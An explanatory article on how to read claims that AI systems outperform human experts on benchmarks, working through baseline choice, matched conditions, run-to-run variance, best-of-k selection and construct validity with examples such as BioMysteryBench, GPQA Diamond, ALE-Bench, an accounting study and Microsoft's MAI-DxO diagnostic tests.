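# Interpreting claims that AI systems exceed human expert baselines on benchmarks

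## What the claim says and what it assumes

Researchers test what an AI system can do by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. They can compare its score with that of human experts if the experts have done the same tasks, or if the same rule can score work the experts have already finished. When the AI system scores higher, the public often hears that it "beats experts". People use such comparisons to judge which work AI could take over and, as Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, to inform policymakers and the public about risks.

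EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), a news article of 1 December, is a typical case. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Readers can at least conclude that Claude's program scored higher than an expert's on those 86 tasks, since this only restates the measurement. Many will also conclude that Claude is now better at scientific programming than the people who do it for a living, which requires further assumptions that the headline does not state.

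### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks together with a rule for marking the answers. In its commonest form, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it is a curated set of questions with their answers. A task is one item in the collection. It may be an exam question that takes a minute, or a job that takes most of a day: Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, give AI agents between 4 and 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, among them the design of an electric aircraft. (An agent is an AI model that works in many steps, running programs and reading the results as it goes.)

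The score is the number that the marking rule produces, for one task or as an average over all of them, and changing the rule can change which system ranks higher. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make existing programs run faster, GPT-6.1 Terra wrote a correct program for all 32 tasks and scored 37.9%. Kimi K3 wrote only 28 correct programs but scored 42.5%, because the rule rewards the size of the speedup as well as correctness.

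A run is one attempt at a task, from the instructions to the submitted answer. Language models usually generate their output partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same task can end differently. Careful studies therefore use several runs.

A human expert baseline is the score that represents human experts in a comparison. Researchers obtain it by having people attempt the same tasks as the AI system. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents. For its baseline, two people who had not written the tasks worked independently on each one, with a soft limit of four hours. The same evaluation scored their work and the models' work.

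Many comparisons involve no such people. Instead, they compare the AI system's work with an expert-made reference, which is work that experts have already finished. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), for example, takes code released with a computer science paper, deletes part of it, and uses the deleted part as the human reference for the agent's replacement. The 86 wins in the headline were over references of this kind.

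A candidate is one of several results from which someone will pick, such as answers to the same task, programs, whole runs or saved versions of a model. A selector is the rule, model or person that does the picking. An oracle is an imagined selector that has access to the true scores and always picks the best candidate. Researchers can select this way after an experiment, when they have the answer key. A person using the system on a new problem usually cannot, though a reliable check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can bring a practical selector close to the oracle's performance.

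### Five premises

The claim starts from an observation, that the AI score is higher than the human figure, and ends in the conclusion that the system does the work better than the experts do. To get from one to the other, a reader has to grant five premises:

1. The human figure represents the experts named in the claim.
2. The people and the machine faced the same task under comparable conditions.
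3. The AI score would recur on a fresh measurement.
4. The selector picked the counted answer without the answer key.
5. The score stands for the work that experts do.

"Expert" can mean a doctoral student, a practitioner with twenty years' experience or the best person in the world at the task, and a score from one of these does not show how the others would perform. Romero and colleagues hold that any "human-level" claim depends on the benchmark and on the people sampled. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines often rest on small samples or on whoever was easy to recruit, and that many are reported without any statement of uncertainty. Sometimes the sample includes no experts at all. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that "superhuman" on many benchmarks has meant a score above average human accuracy. *Measuring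 Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes drawing baselines from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits its aim of comparing AI with the full range of human ability, but outscoring such a sample would not show that a system can outscore a specialist.

Even when the experts are well chosen, the comparison can be unfair if they and the AI system are tested under different conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that people and machines should receive the same instructions and any worked examples, answer in the same format and have the same access to outside tools. They should also have similar amounts of time, since an expert with one hour and an agent with twelve are hardly doing the same task. An exact match is seldom possible. The human participants in *AppSci-Bench* worked under conditions "matched to the agent as closely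 as practicable". They could question the same simulated business user and run tests in the task's development environment. Other benchmarks compare the AI system with a program or paper that experts wrote for their own purposes. Those experts never took the test, and they may not have been trying to meet the benchmark's scoring rule.

Whether a system beats an expert baseline can also depend on chance. A system that scored 62% last week may score 58% this week with nothing changed, which would reverse its comparison with an expert at 60%. *Accelerate Bench* compares 16 agents, each run once per task, and warns that single runs do not reliably rank agents a few points apart. Single runs are unlikely to be more reliable for comparing an agent with a person. More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty, because scores can also change with a different set of tasks of the same kind. Cole and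 colleagues ran each model eight times per task, and their average for Claude Opus 5.5, 41.6%, still has a 95% interval from 36.0% to 47.1%. Most of that width comes from differences between tasks, which further runs on the same 26 tasks would not remove.

The requirement that the selector work without the answer key is easy to overlook, because a score can be published without the number of candidates the selector chose from. The worked example below is mainly about this premise.

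Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is named after. For a benchmark, the question is whether the score represents the experts' work. Experts decide which problems deserve attention and when a result is good enough to use, but most benchmarks choose the problems in advance, and many set the standard too. A score can also obscure what it does measure. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) at first combined three different neuroscience operations into one task with one weighted score, then split it into three after a first round of runs because a high score on one operation could hide failure on another.

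A model that does well on a test may also do worse under conditions the test left out. On Cole and colleagues' tasks, models scored on average 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they could try their solutions on. An engineer would expect the hidden cases from the task description, so the lower score better indicates how the solutions would perform in use.

### Ten tasks and three scores

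Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and every answer is right or wrong. An expert attempts each task once and solves six. An AI system attempts each task ten times. It solves four on the first attempt, and eight if a task counts as solved when at least one of the ten attempts is right. If the system must submit one of its ten answers to each task, chosen without seeing the answer key, it solves five.

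| What counts | Tasks solved | Total | More than the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, single attempt | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | |
| System, first try | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 4 | No |
| System, at least one of ten tries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 8 | Yes |
| System, the answer it chose itself | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 5 | No |

The claim that the system beats the expert is true for the score of eight and false for the scores of four and five. All three scores are calculated correctly from the same system's hundred tries, but they use different rules for choosing which answer counts for each task. The eight is the oracle score, which requires someone to check ten answers per task against the key and keep a right one if there is one. Someone who brings the system a new problem of this kind and cannot check the answers gets either the first answer or the system's own pick, so the scores of four and five are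 the ones relevant to that person's decision.

Letting the system choose among its ten answers helped on some tasks and hurt on at least one. On tasks 3 and 8 it rejected a wrong first answer for a later, right one, but on task 4 it discarded a right first answer. On tasks 5 and 9 at least one of the ten answers was right, but the system submitted a wrong one. The count of eight shows that the system can produce right answers to eight tasks, and that a better selector could raise its score above the expert's six without any better problem-solving. It does not show that the system has such a selector. The comparison is also uneven because the expert had only one attempt at each task. With ten attempts and someone using the answer key to pick out a right answer, the expert might also have scored above six.

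Gaps of this size occur in practice. On Cole and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 41.6% over its eight runs per task, and scores 58.4% if the grader picks the best run on each task afterwards. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are 44.2% and 58.3%, so it leads on the average while Claude Opus 5.5 leads slightly on the best run. An agent that chose among its runs by its own scores on the practice cases would keep about half of the gain over the average.

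The candidates can also come from different systems. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) pools ten public submissions for each of 450 programming tasks and finds that on 384 of them at least one submission matches or beats the reference solution. The paper calls this an optimistic estimate because no single submission has to reach the reference on all 384 tasks. Reading 384 out of 450 as one agent's score would credit that agent with other agents' successes.

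### When a premise fails

Each premise can hold or fail independently of the others. If the system in the example had solved eight of the ten tasks on its first try, and did so again a week later, luck and selection would no longer be grounds for objection. But the expert might still have been a beginner, or have had twenty minutes where the system had a day, or the tasks might be puzzles that no one in the profession has to solve. Conversely, researchers can recruit excellent experts and match the conditions carefully, then spoil the comparison by reporting the best of ten runs.

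A claim can therefore be strong on most of these points and open on one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and draws conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience, at least two for each of eight tasks, and gave them the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models. The baseline was the best human attempt on each task. Each model had six runs per task, and the submission that counted was chosen without using the test scores, which the model did not see. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The lower end is not far above parity, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the result meets the first four premises better than most. The fifth is less secure, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately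 chose tasks whose results come back quickly and are easy to check, and much research is not like that.

A failed premise weakens the claim that the system is better, but it doesn't show that the experts are better. In the ten-task example, setting aside the oracle's score of eight leaves the system with five and the expert with six. Concluding that experts beat the system from a one-task difference, with one expert on one occasion, would be as rash as the original conclusion that the system beat experts. If the expert had too little time, more time might have raised the human score above the system's or made no difference, and only a new measurement could show which. A fair comparison can also remain unsettled. In *AppSci-Bench*, the agent trails the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks, but neither side is consistently ahead.

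Some benchmark flaws put the AI system at a disadvantage. Cole and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which a frontier agent already closed two thirds of the gap between the starting solution and the estimated ceiling, and they caution that their results do not describe typical engineering work. A model's low score on such a benchmark is partly due to that filter, and the same model might do considerably better on everyday engineering tasks.

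## Whose performance the human number records

Researchers can calculate several different human baselines from the same experts' answers, and an AI system can beat one of them while falling well short of another. A report may give the average expert's score, the best expert's score, the result of a vote, or the share of tasks that at least one expert solved. If the people took part in a contest, the baseline may be a place in the ranking.

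### One panel, four scores

Suppose five equally skilled experts attempt all ten tasks of a benchmark. Each has a 40% chance of solving any given task, independently of the others.

| What stands for "the experts" | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote (at least three of the five are right) | 32% |
| The average expert | 40% |
| The expert with the highest total | 58% |
| At least one of the five is right (pooled score) | 92% |

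If five experts each fail 60% of tasks independently, all five fail on about 8% of them (0.6⁵), and at least one succeeds on the other 92%. An AI system that solves 70% would score far above the average expert's 40% and far below the panel's pooled 92%. Jaffe and Sherburn set a demanding bar of this pooled kind by taking the best human attempt on each task. For repeated attempts by one model, the same statistic is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

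The top scorer's 58% is mostly luck, since all five experts are equally good and one of them usually scores high by chance. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, luck would matter less, and the highest of the five scores would average about 46%.

Voting lowers the score in this example because each expert is wrong more often than right. If each expert solved 60% of tasks, a majority vote would raise the score to 68%. Some studies settle disagreements between experts instead of counting votes. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether models notice missing details in descriptions of research ideas, scores its human researchers on the answers that remain after disagreements are settled. On 50 real-world records, they scored 52% at locating the defect, well ahead of the models. Because that figure is for the group's settled answers, a model that scores below it might still do better than a typical member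 of the group.

Real experts learn from the same textbooks and tend to get stuck on the same problems, so their results are not independent. If all five solved the same four tasks and failed the same six, every row of the table would read 40%. Readers can therefore infer little from a pooled score alone about how well any one expert did.

### When the experts' failures define the group

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports a comparison that depends heavily on a pooled score. The benchmark has 99 questions about real biological data, such as which gene researchers had switched off in a set of samples. The answers come from recorded facts about the data, such as a laboratory test result showing which virus a patient had, so a question can have a known answer even if no expert can work it out from the data supplied.

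Anthropic asked up to five specialists to answer each question from scratch. It labelled 76 questions "human-solvable" because at least one specialist solved them. No specialist solved another 27. Anthropic discarded four of these as faulty and labelled the remaining 23 "human-difficult". Each model then attempted every question five times. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 82.6% on the human-solvable questions and 29.6% on the human-difficult ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*.

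The experts scored 0% in the second result because Anthropic put any question that an expert solved in the other group. The model's 30% should therefore not be read as a win over the experts. By the same definition, the panel's pooled score on the human-solvable questions is 100%, and the model scored 82.6% on them. If Anthropic had instead grouped the questions that Mythos Preview failed on all five attempts, the model would have scored zero, and any expert who had solved one would have put the panel ahead.

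The experts' score of zero also might not recur with a new panel. In the earlier example, all five experts fail about eight tasks in a hundred by bad luck alone, and a new panel of the same skill would solve most of those. BioMysteryBench's questions surely differ in difficulty, so a second panel would solve a smaller share of the 23. It could still solve some, and The Decoder also notes that a larger or differently composed panel might have.

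The 30% does show that the model can find answers that several specialists missed. Anthropic's examination of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggests two reasons. Opus 4.6 could draw on knowledge that a person would have had to gather from many papers and databases, and when it was uncertain, it tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on.

Opus 4.6 was much less reliable on the difficult questions, however. Of the questions it solved at least once, it solved 86% of the human-solvable ones in at least four of its five attempts, but only 44% of the human-difficult ones. Anthropic had Mythos Preview carry out this analysis and judged that it held up. Together with the model's 23.5% average on the human-difficult group, the published shares imply that Opus 4.6 solved only nine of the 23 questions at least once, and four of those nine reliably. One question more or less would therefore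 move the 44% by about 11 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar drop, from 75% to 22%, so the direction of the drop is more believable than its exact size.

Anthropic's analysis calls a model's success on a question "brittle" if the model solves it in one or two attempts out of five. The human panel's successes may be no more dependable, because a question counts as human-solvable if a single expert out of five got it right.

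A set of questions that everybody failed is also likely to include bad ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company removed six human-difficult questions (26% of them) and three human-solvable ones (4%) after outside feedback. Opus 5 scored 49.4% on the 17 difficult questions that remained, but part of its lead over Mythos Preview, which scored 29.6% on the original 23, may come from the removal. If all of Mythos Preview's correct answers were on the remaining 17, its score on them would have been 40%.

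At least one expert solved 73 of the 90 remaining questions, a pooled score of 81%. Opus 5 scored 90.1% on these 73 and 49.4% on the other 17, or 82% across all 90. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports similar scores on its *BioMysteryBench* leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81% in November 2026 and Opus 5 scored 79%, with refusals to answer counted as failures.

A single typical attempt by these models solves about as many questions as up to five experts solved between them. The average expert cannot have scored above the pooled 81%, and probably scored well below it. If five experts had tried every question and each of the 73 solved questions had been solved by only one of them, their average score would have been 16%. This comparison is better evidence for the models than the 30% on the human-difficult group, because it covers all the questions and compares the models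 with a demanding human statistic.

### The changing expert score on GPQA

For GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry released in 2023, researchers instead selected questions based on experts' successes. They paid specialists to write questions and asked other specialists in the same fields to answer them. The second group agreed with the writer's answer 65% of the time. The researchers then read this group's explanations and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the specialist acknowledged a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

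The adjusted figure of 74% was meant to estimate how many of the questions have a sound answer. It is generous as a measure of human performance, especially beside a model's score, because experts were not penalised for mistakes they recognised afterwards, while models are penalised for all of theirs.

Most later comparisons use a smaller set, GPQA Diamond. Its creators kept a question only if both specialists had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear mistake. Those specialists' scores on Diamond are therefore high partly because their own answers determined which questions stayed.

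In 2024 OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and reported that its model o1 had surpassed them. According to a news report quoted by Human Progress, the experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%. Using new experts was a sensible remedy because they had played no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in every respect.

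At the time, the choice of baseline mattered because o1 was 13 points above the original 65%, about eight above the new experts and only four above the adjusted 74%. These figures come from different sets of questions, so the differences are only rough estimates of its lead. The choice matters much less now, because the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* tests had reached 95.45% by September 2026, well above every published version of the expert baseline. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI, a research group, also considers GPQA saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

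### Ranks and ratings

Contests offer far more human results than a typical baseline study. For *ALE-Bench*, Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) used 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions that each attract about 1,000 people. The problems, such as planning delivery routes, have no known best solution, so contestants keep trying to improve their scores. The researchers ran each AI system's program under the contest's rules and worked out where it would have placed.

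AtCoder, the company that runs the contests, converts each placing into a number it calls performance, usually between 0 and 3,500. It combines a contestant's performances over time into a rating. Imajuku and colleagues used the same 40 results to calculate the average performance and the rating of o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that spent four hours improving its program for each problem. The model was in the top 11.8% of active contestants by rating and the top 22.3% by average performance.

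The rating rewards high placings without penalising low ones. AtCoder designed it this way so that people would not submit only when they expected to do well, and would risk bold approaches. But it flatters a system that does brilliantly on a few problems and modestly on many. The model's results differed from those of people with similar ratings:

| | Performance of 1,600 or more | Performance of 2,400 or more |
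|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high (rating 2,104) | 32.5% of problems | 5.0% |
| People rated 2,050 to 2,150 | 56.2% | 4.0% |

The model produced outstanding results about as often as these people did, but good results much less often. Its rate of good results was similar to that of contestants rated between 1,600 and 1,700, who reached a performance of 1,600 in 33.9% of contests. Imajuku and colleagues conclude that ratings tend to overstate the skill of AI systems, and recommend using average performance instead.

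The choice between rating and average performance can determine whether a model scores above or below the average contestant. When o3-high, another OpenAI model, wrote its programs without the four hours of refinement, its rating was 1,456, above the human average of 1,414, but its average performance was 1,044, below the human average of 1,260.

Ranks also depend on which contests are counted. On a subset of ten problems, o4-mini-high ranked in the top 48.2% by rating and the top 31.2% by average performance, so here its rank by rating was the worse of the two. Imajuku and colleagues note that ratings can fall well below the real skill of a person who has entered very few contests. They advise at least five, but even with ten, the model's rank was far from its rank on all 40.

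The rank is relative to AtCoder users who have entered at least five contests. Some of them are professionals, and all were interested enough to keep entering. A place in the top 11.8% of this group could correspond to a very different place among people who plan delivery routes for a living.

### Twelve accountants and four tasks

It is also unclear how much a small study's result would change with different participants or tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports such a study from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI models. Twelve licensed accountants worked through four simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting, an earlier Mercor benchmark. In each task, they had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results for the month-end accounts.

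The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. Mercor had meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement, so it instead compared the model with people working without AI.

There are two sources of sampling error in the human average. Some people are better than others, and some tasks are harder than others. If P people each attempt the same T tasks, the standard error of their average score is roughly

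√(a²/P + b²/T),

where a is the standard deviation of scores between people and b the standard deviation between tasks. (A full calculation would add a term for people who happen to be good or bad at particular tasks.) Suppose a is 15 points and b is 25. Twelve people and four tasks then give a standard error of about 13 points. Recruiting another twelve people would barely change it, while adding four more tasks would reduce it to about 10.

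Comparing people with a machine on the same tasks removes some of this error, because a hard task can lower both scores. The error that remains depends on how much the gap between the scores varies from task to task.

Twelve people are enough to support Barton's conclusion about the average accountant on these four tasks. Even if five had scored 90% and seven had scored zero, about the widest possible spread, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 67%, well below the model's 100%.

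A sample of twelve is much less informative about the best accountants. The models beat even the best participant, as Barton writes, but if one accountant in twenty could complete such tasks perfectly, a random sample of twelve would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including none of them. It is also unclear which accountants the sample represents. Barton calls the participants junior, though they averaged about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had expected juniors to score 30% and mid-level accountants 55%, so the participants' average of 37% is slightly better than expected if they count as junior, but much worse if they count as mid-level.

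The small number of tasks is the more serious limit. If Opus 5 could reliably complete only half of all tasks of this kind, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that it could complete all four tasks in a random sample. Twenty perfect attempts show that it is dependable on these four tasks, but not how well it would do on others.

There is also evidence that the four tasks were easier than those in the full benchmark. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks on which the leading model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on a typical attempt. Anthropic does not consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5, so simplifying the tasks probably accounts for much of the difference between 56.4% and 100%. It is unknown how accountants would do on the full versions.

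Mercor first designed the tasks to defeat AI models, and they came to include requirements that are easy to miss and that build on one another. Overlooking one number could lead to a very low score, so an average of 37% does not mean that accountants normally get 63% of their work wrong. Barton acknowledges this and says the results do not show that AI can replace accountants, whose work also includes talking to clients and asking the right questions.

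Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Fortune (2026), the company says it hired 30,000 contractors in a year, some of whom teach AI models to do their own kinds of work. Evidence that models have mastered existing tasks could encourage AI developers to buy harder ones. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, but it would be more convincing if a group that does not sell such tasks repeated the study with more tasks and with accountants at several levels of seniority.

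### How people and tasks enter the sample

The participants usually aren't a random sample of the profession, and the tasks usually aren't a random sample of its work, although the calculations above assume that they are. *PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently AI systems play an assigned character, recruited its human participants by snowball sampling, in which people already in a study help recruit others. The sample grew from 20 people to 63 in five waves, and recruitment stopped once the scores seemed stable.

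To check stability, the researchers compared all participants so far with those up to the previous wave, and found no significant differences. This check is weak because 53 of the 63 people in the final comparison were also in the group they were compared with, so a large difference was unlikely. More importantly, a snowball sample can settle on a stable score that is wrong for the wider population, because people tend to recruit others like themselves. *PICon* acknowledges that its recruitment method limits how representative the baseline is. A baseline from experts who all come from one company's network can have the same problem.

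Tasks have a similar problem, because few benchmarks choose them at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at major conferences up to 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set, and 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. For the rest, a standard error can suggest how much scores would vary with other tasks chosen in the same way, but it cannot correct for a method that favours tasks on which either the humans or the AI system does unusually well.

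### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the articles compared results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare any results. The review covers publications only through 2024, so it doesn't show whether practice has improved since.

Existing human baselines are often hard to interpret. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 published baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They accept that human baselines are useful and offer the checklist to researchers planning new ones.

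Developers could supply some of the missing information in a single sentence. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also justify their choice of human figure if it is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's. For a comparison like BioMysteryBench's, they would have to explain why one correct answer from up to five experts represents human performance while the model's score is an average over its attempts.

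## Whether people and machine worked under the same conditions

Even well-chosen experts can score low because of the conditions they worked under. They may have had less time than the AI system, less money for computing or laboratory tests, or no access to their usual tools and reference works. Preparation can also differ, since developers may spend months adjusting a system to a kind of problem the experts first see on the day of the test. Pay and instructions affect how hard people try. Feedback during the task, such as a provisional score, helps whoever receives it correct mistakes. A task may also fall outside an expert's specialty, whereas a language model has learned from text on all specialties.

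Whether such a difference makes a comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is for. Researchers who want to know who is more able should give people and machine the same resources. Those who want to know who does better in normal practice should let each side work as it usually does, even if their resources then differ. A doctor might phone a colleague, for example, while an agent might work through the night. Forbidding doctors to look anything up may isolate their own ability, but the result is a poor guide to medical practice, where they look things up all the time.

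### Doctors with and without references

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against doctors who could not use references, and later against doctors who could. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier test, which turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The journal selects these cases for difficulty and teaching value. The participant, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers, and invents plausible results for tests that the published case does not mention. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

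MAI-DxO has a language model play all five doctors on a panel. One doctor, for example, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. The most accurate version, which used OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. The 21 physicians Microsoft recruited averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

The physicians saw the same opening sentences as the system and questioned the same model, with no limit on time or tests. But Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. The published cases are online, so a search could have found the answer, and some search engines show AI-generated summaries that might have given hints.

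The ban makes some sense if the aim is to compare ability on equal terms, because the system had no search engine either. But working from memory handicaps a person more than a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of medical literature, possibly including some of the cases. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest, so memorised cases probably do not explain its score.

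Other conditions differed. Microsoft's team developed the system on the 248 older cases, while the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right and so could not adapt to the exercise. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, presumably less than a doctor would spend on a baffling patient in hospital.

The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, whereas the system's headline score covers all 304. This mismatch matters less because the AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so comparing scores on those alone would not have reduced Microsoft's lead.

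Microsoft's researchers published a new version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the tool, MAI-DxO, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. According to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), doctors were right on 22% of cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO was right on 83%.

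If the doctors with and without references were otherwise alike, references narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points, or a little under a quarter. The 2025 study's ban on references therefore exaggerated the system's lead, but most of the lead remains without the ban. Any doctor who found the original article online would have inflated the doctors' 36% score.

The Science study also allows a comparison of spending. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news column, gives these figures for the New England Journal cases, with costs that the researchers estimated from the tests and visits each participant ordered:

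| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 without the panel | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 and a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

In its standard form, MAI-DxO spent 15% more than the doctors, so part of its lead could have come from extra tests. Extra tests can't be the main explanation, though, because the version with a budget spent less than half as much as the doctors and was still right more than twice as often. Nearly all of the lead comes from the model rather than from setting a panel of five against a doctor working alone, since GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the panel.

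The doctors in the 2025 study had no references and spent only $2,963 per case. If the doctors with references also ordered more tests, some of their improvement may have come from the tests rather than the references.

The main remaining difference is specialty. Seventeen of the 21 physicians in the 2025 study worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. DoNews describes the doctors in the new version as mainly general practitioners and general internists, working alone. Many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. On a second set of 325 emergency patients, which should be closer to a generalist's ordinary work, the system scored about 80% and the doctors about 47%, a gap of 33 points, compared with 47 points on the journal cases. A better fit between doctors and cases may explain part of the difference, though the two sets will also differ in other ways.

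Together, the two versions are strong evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses written cases more accurately than a generalist working alone, with or without references. They don't show how it compares with the specialist or hospital team who would take over such a patient.

### Objections from the medical profession

Nori and colleagues raised several of these problems themselves. They call their measurement of physicians a first-order approximation, and acknowledge that doctors normally consult colleagues, refer difficult patients and use search engines. They consider it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases. They ask whether AI should compete with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams, and say the system could help in remote and poorly resourced places. Comparing it with a single physician makes sense for a clinic that has no specialist to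 call, but in a large hospital the relevant comparison is with the team.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discount the 2025 result for similar reasons in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of comparisons between AI and experts. They add that the result came from a preprint in which Microsoft-affiliated authors evaluated a Microsoft product. Publication in Science and the group with references address two of their criticisms, but Microsoft still ran the test.

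Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to the contest between AI and doctors in *AI vs doctors*, a post on a blog of the medical journal BMJ. They argue that developers should aim to make good doctors better rather than replace them. On that view, the most useful comparison would be between doctors who use the system and doctors who do not. The 2025 study could not provide that comparison because its physicians were forbidden to use language models.

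The American Medical Association's best-known objection is to a different publication, a 2026 survey of hundreds of studies in the association's journal by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They concluded that in cognitive medical work, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*, reports that the association's chief executive, John Whyte, disputed this. Whyte said that some of the studies were simulations instead of blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the conclusion. He cited one in which most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from chatbots. He sees potential in the tools, but wants a physician to govern the care plan in which they are used.

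Whyte made these remarks several weeks before the Science paper appeared, so they are not a reply to it. His point about simulations also applies to MAI-DxO. In Microsoft's exercise, a model answers every sufficiently specific question in clear clinical language. This helps both the doctors and the system, but it removes any advantage doctors have in getting the same facts from a confused or frightened patient.

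Emanuel and Khosla expect AI's lead over physicians to grow because the technology is improving rapidly. Even if they are right, higher scores on simulations would not address Whyte's objection, but a trial with patients could. According to DoNews, Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which emergency patients will talk to the system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently.

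### How a time limit can reverse the result

Experts and AI systems often improve at different rates when given more time, so the length of a test can determine which scores higher. The standard example is RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks released in November 2024 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Margondai and colleagues, citing Stanford University's AI Index, report that the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

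A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose experts score 0.1 after two hours, most of which they spend reading the code, and gain 0.225 each time their working time doubles. An agent scores 0.4 after two hours because it reads and types quickly, but it soon runs out of good ideas and gains only 0.025 per doubling. After d doublings the scores are equal when

0.1 + 0.225d = 0.4 + 0.025d,

which gives d = 1.5, or about 5.7 hours. The agent leads four to one at two hours and trails one to two at 32. Headlines based on the two tests would contradict each other, although both would report correct measurements.

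METR's 32-hour budget was the total across several separate attempts, of which only the best counted. The experts' lead at that budget therefore reflects repeated tries as well as more working time, and does not show what a person would achieve in a single 32-hour attempt.

A year later, Intology (2025), an AI research company, introduced Locus as the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI research and development. Locus works autonomously for several days, and Intology said that the system achieved superhuman results on RE-Bench "given the same resources as humans". If so, Locus had overcome the weakness of the 2024 agents, which fell behind the human experts at longer time limits.

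Intology's announcement thread on X, which links to a longer blog post, contains neither a RE-Bench score nor the number of hours. A reader of the thread cannot tell how large the lead was or whether it would hold at a different budget. "The same resources" is also ambiguous. If Intology compared one run of several days with pooled results from shorter human attempts, the total hours could be equal even though no person had worked on a task for that long. To check the claim, an outsider would need the score at each budget, the number of runs and how the human hours were added up.

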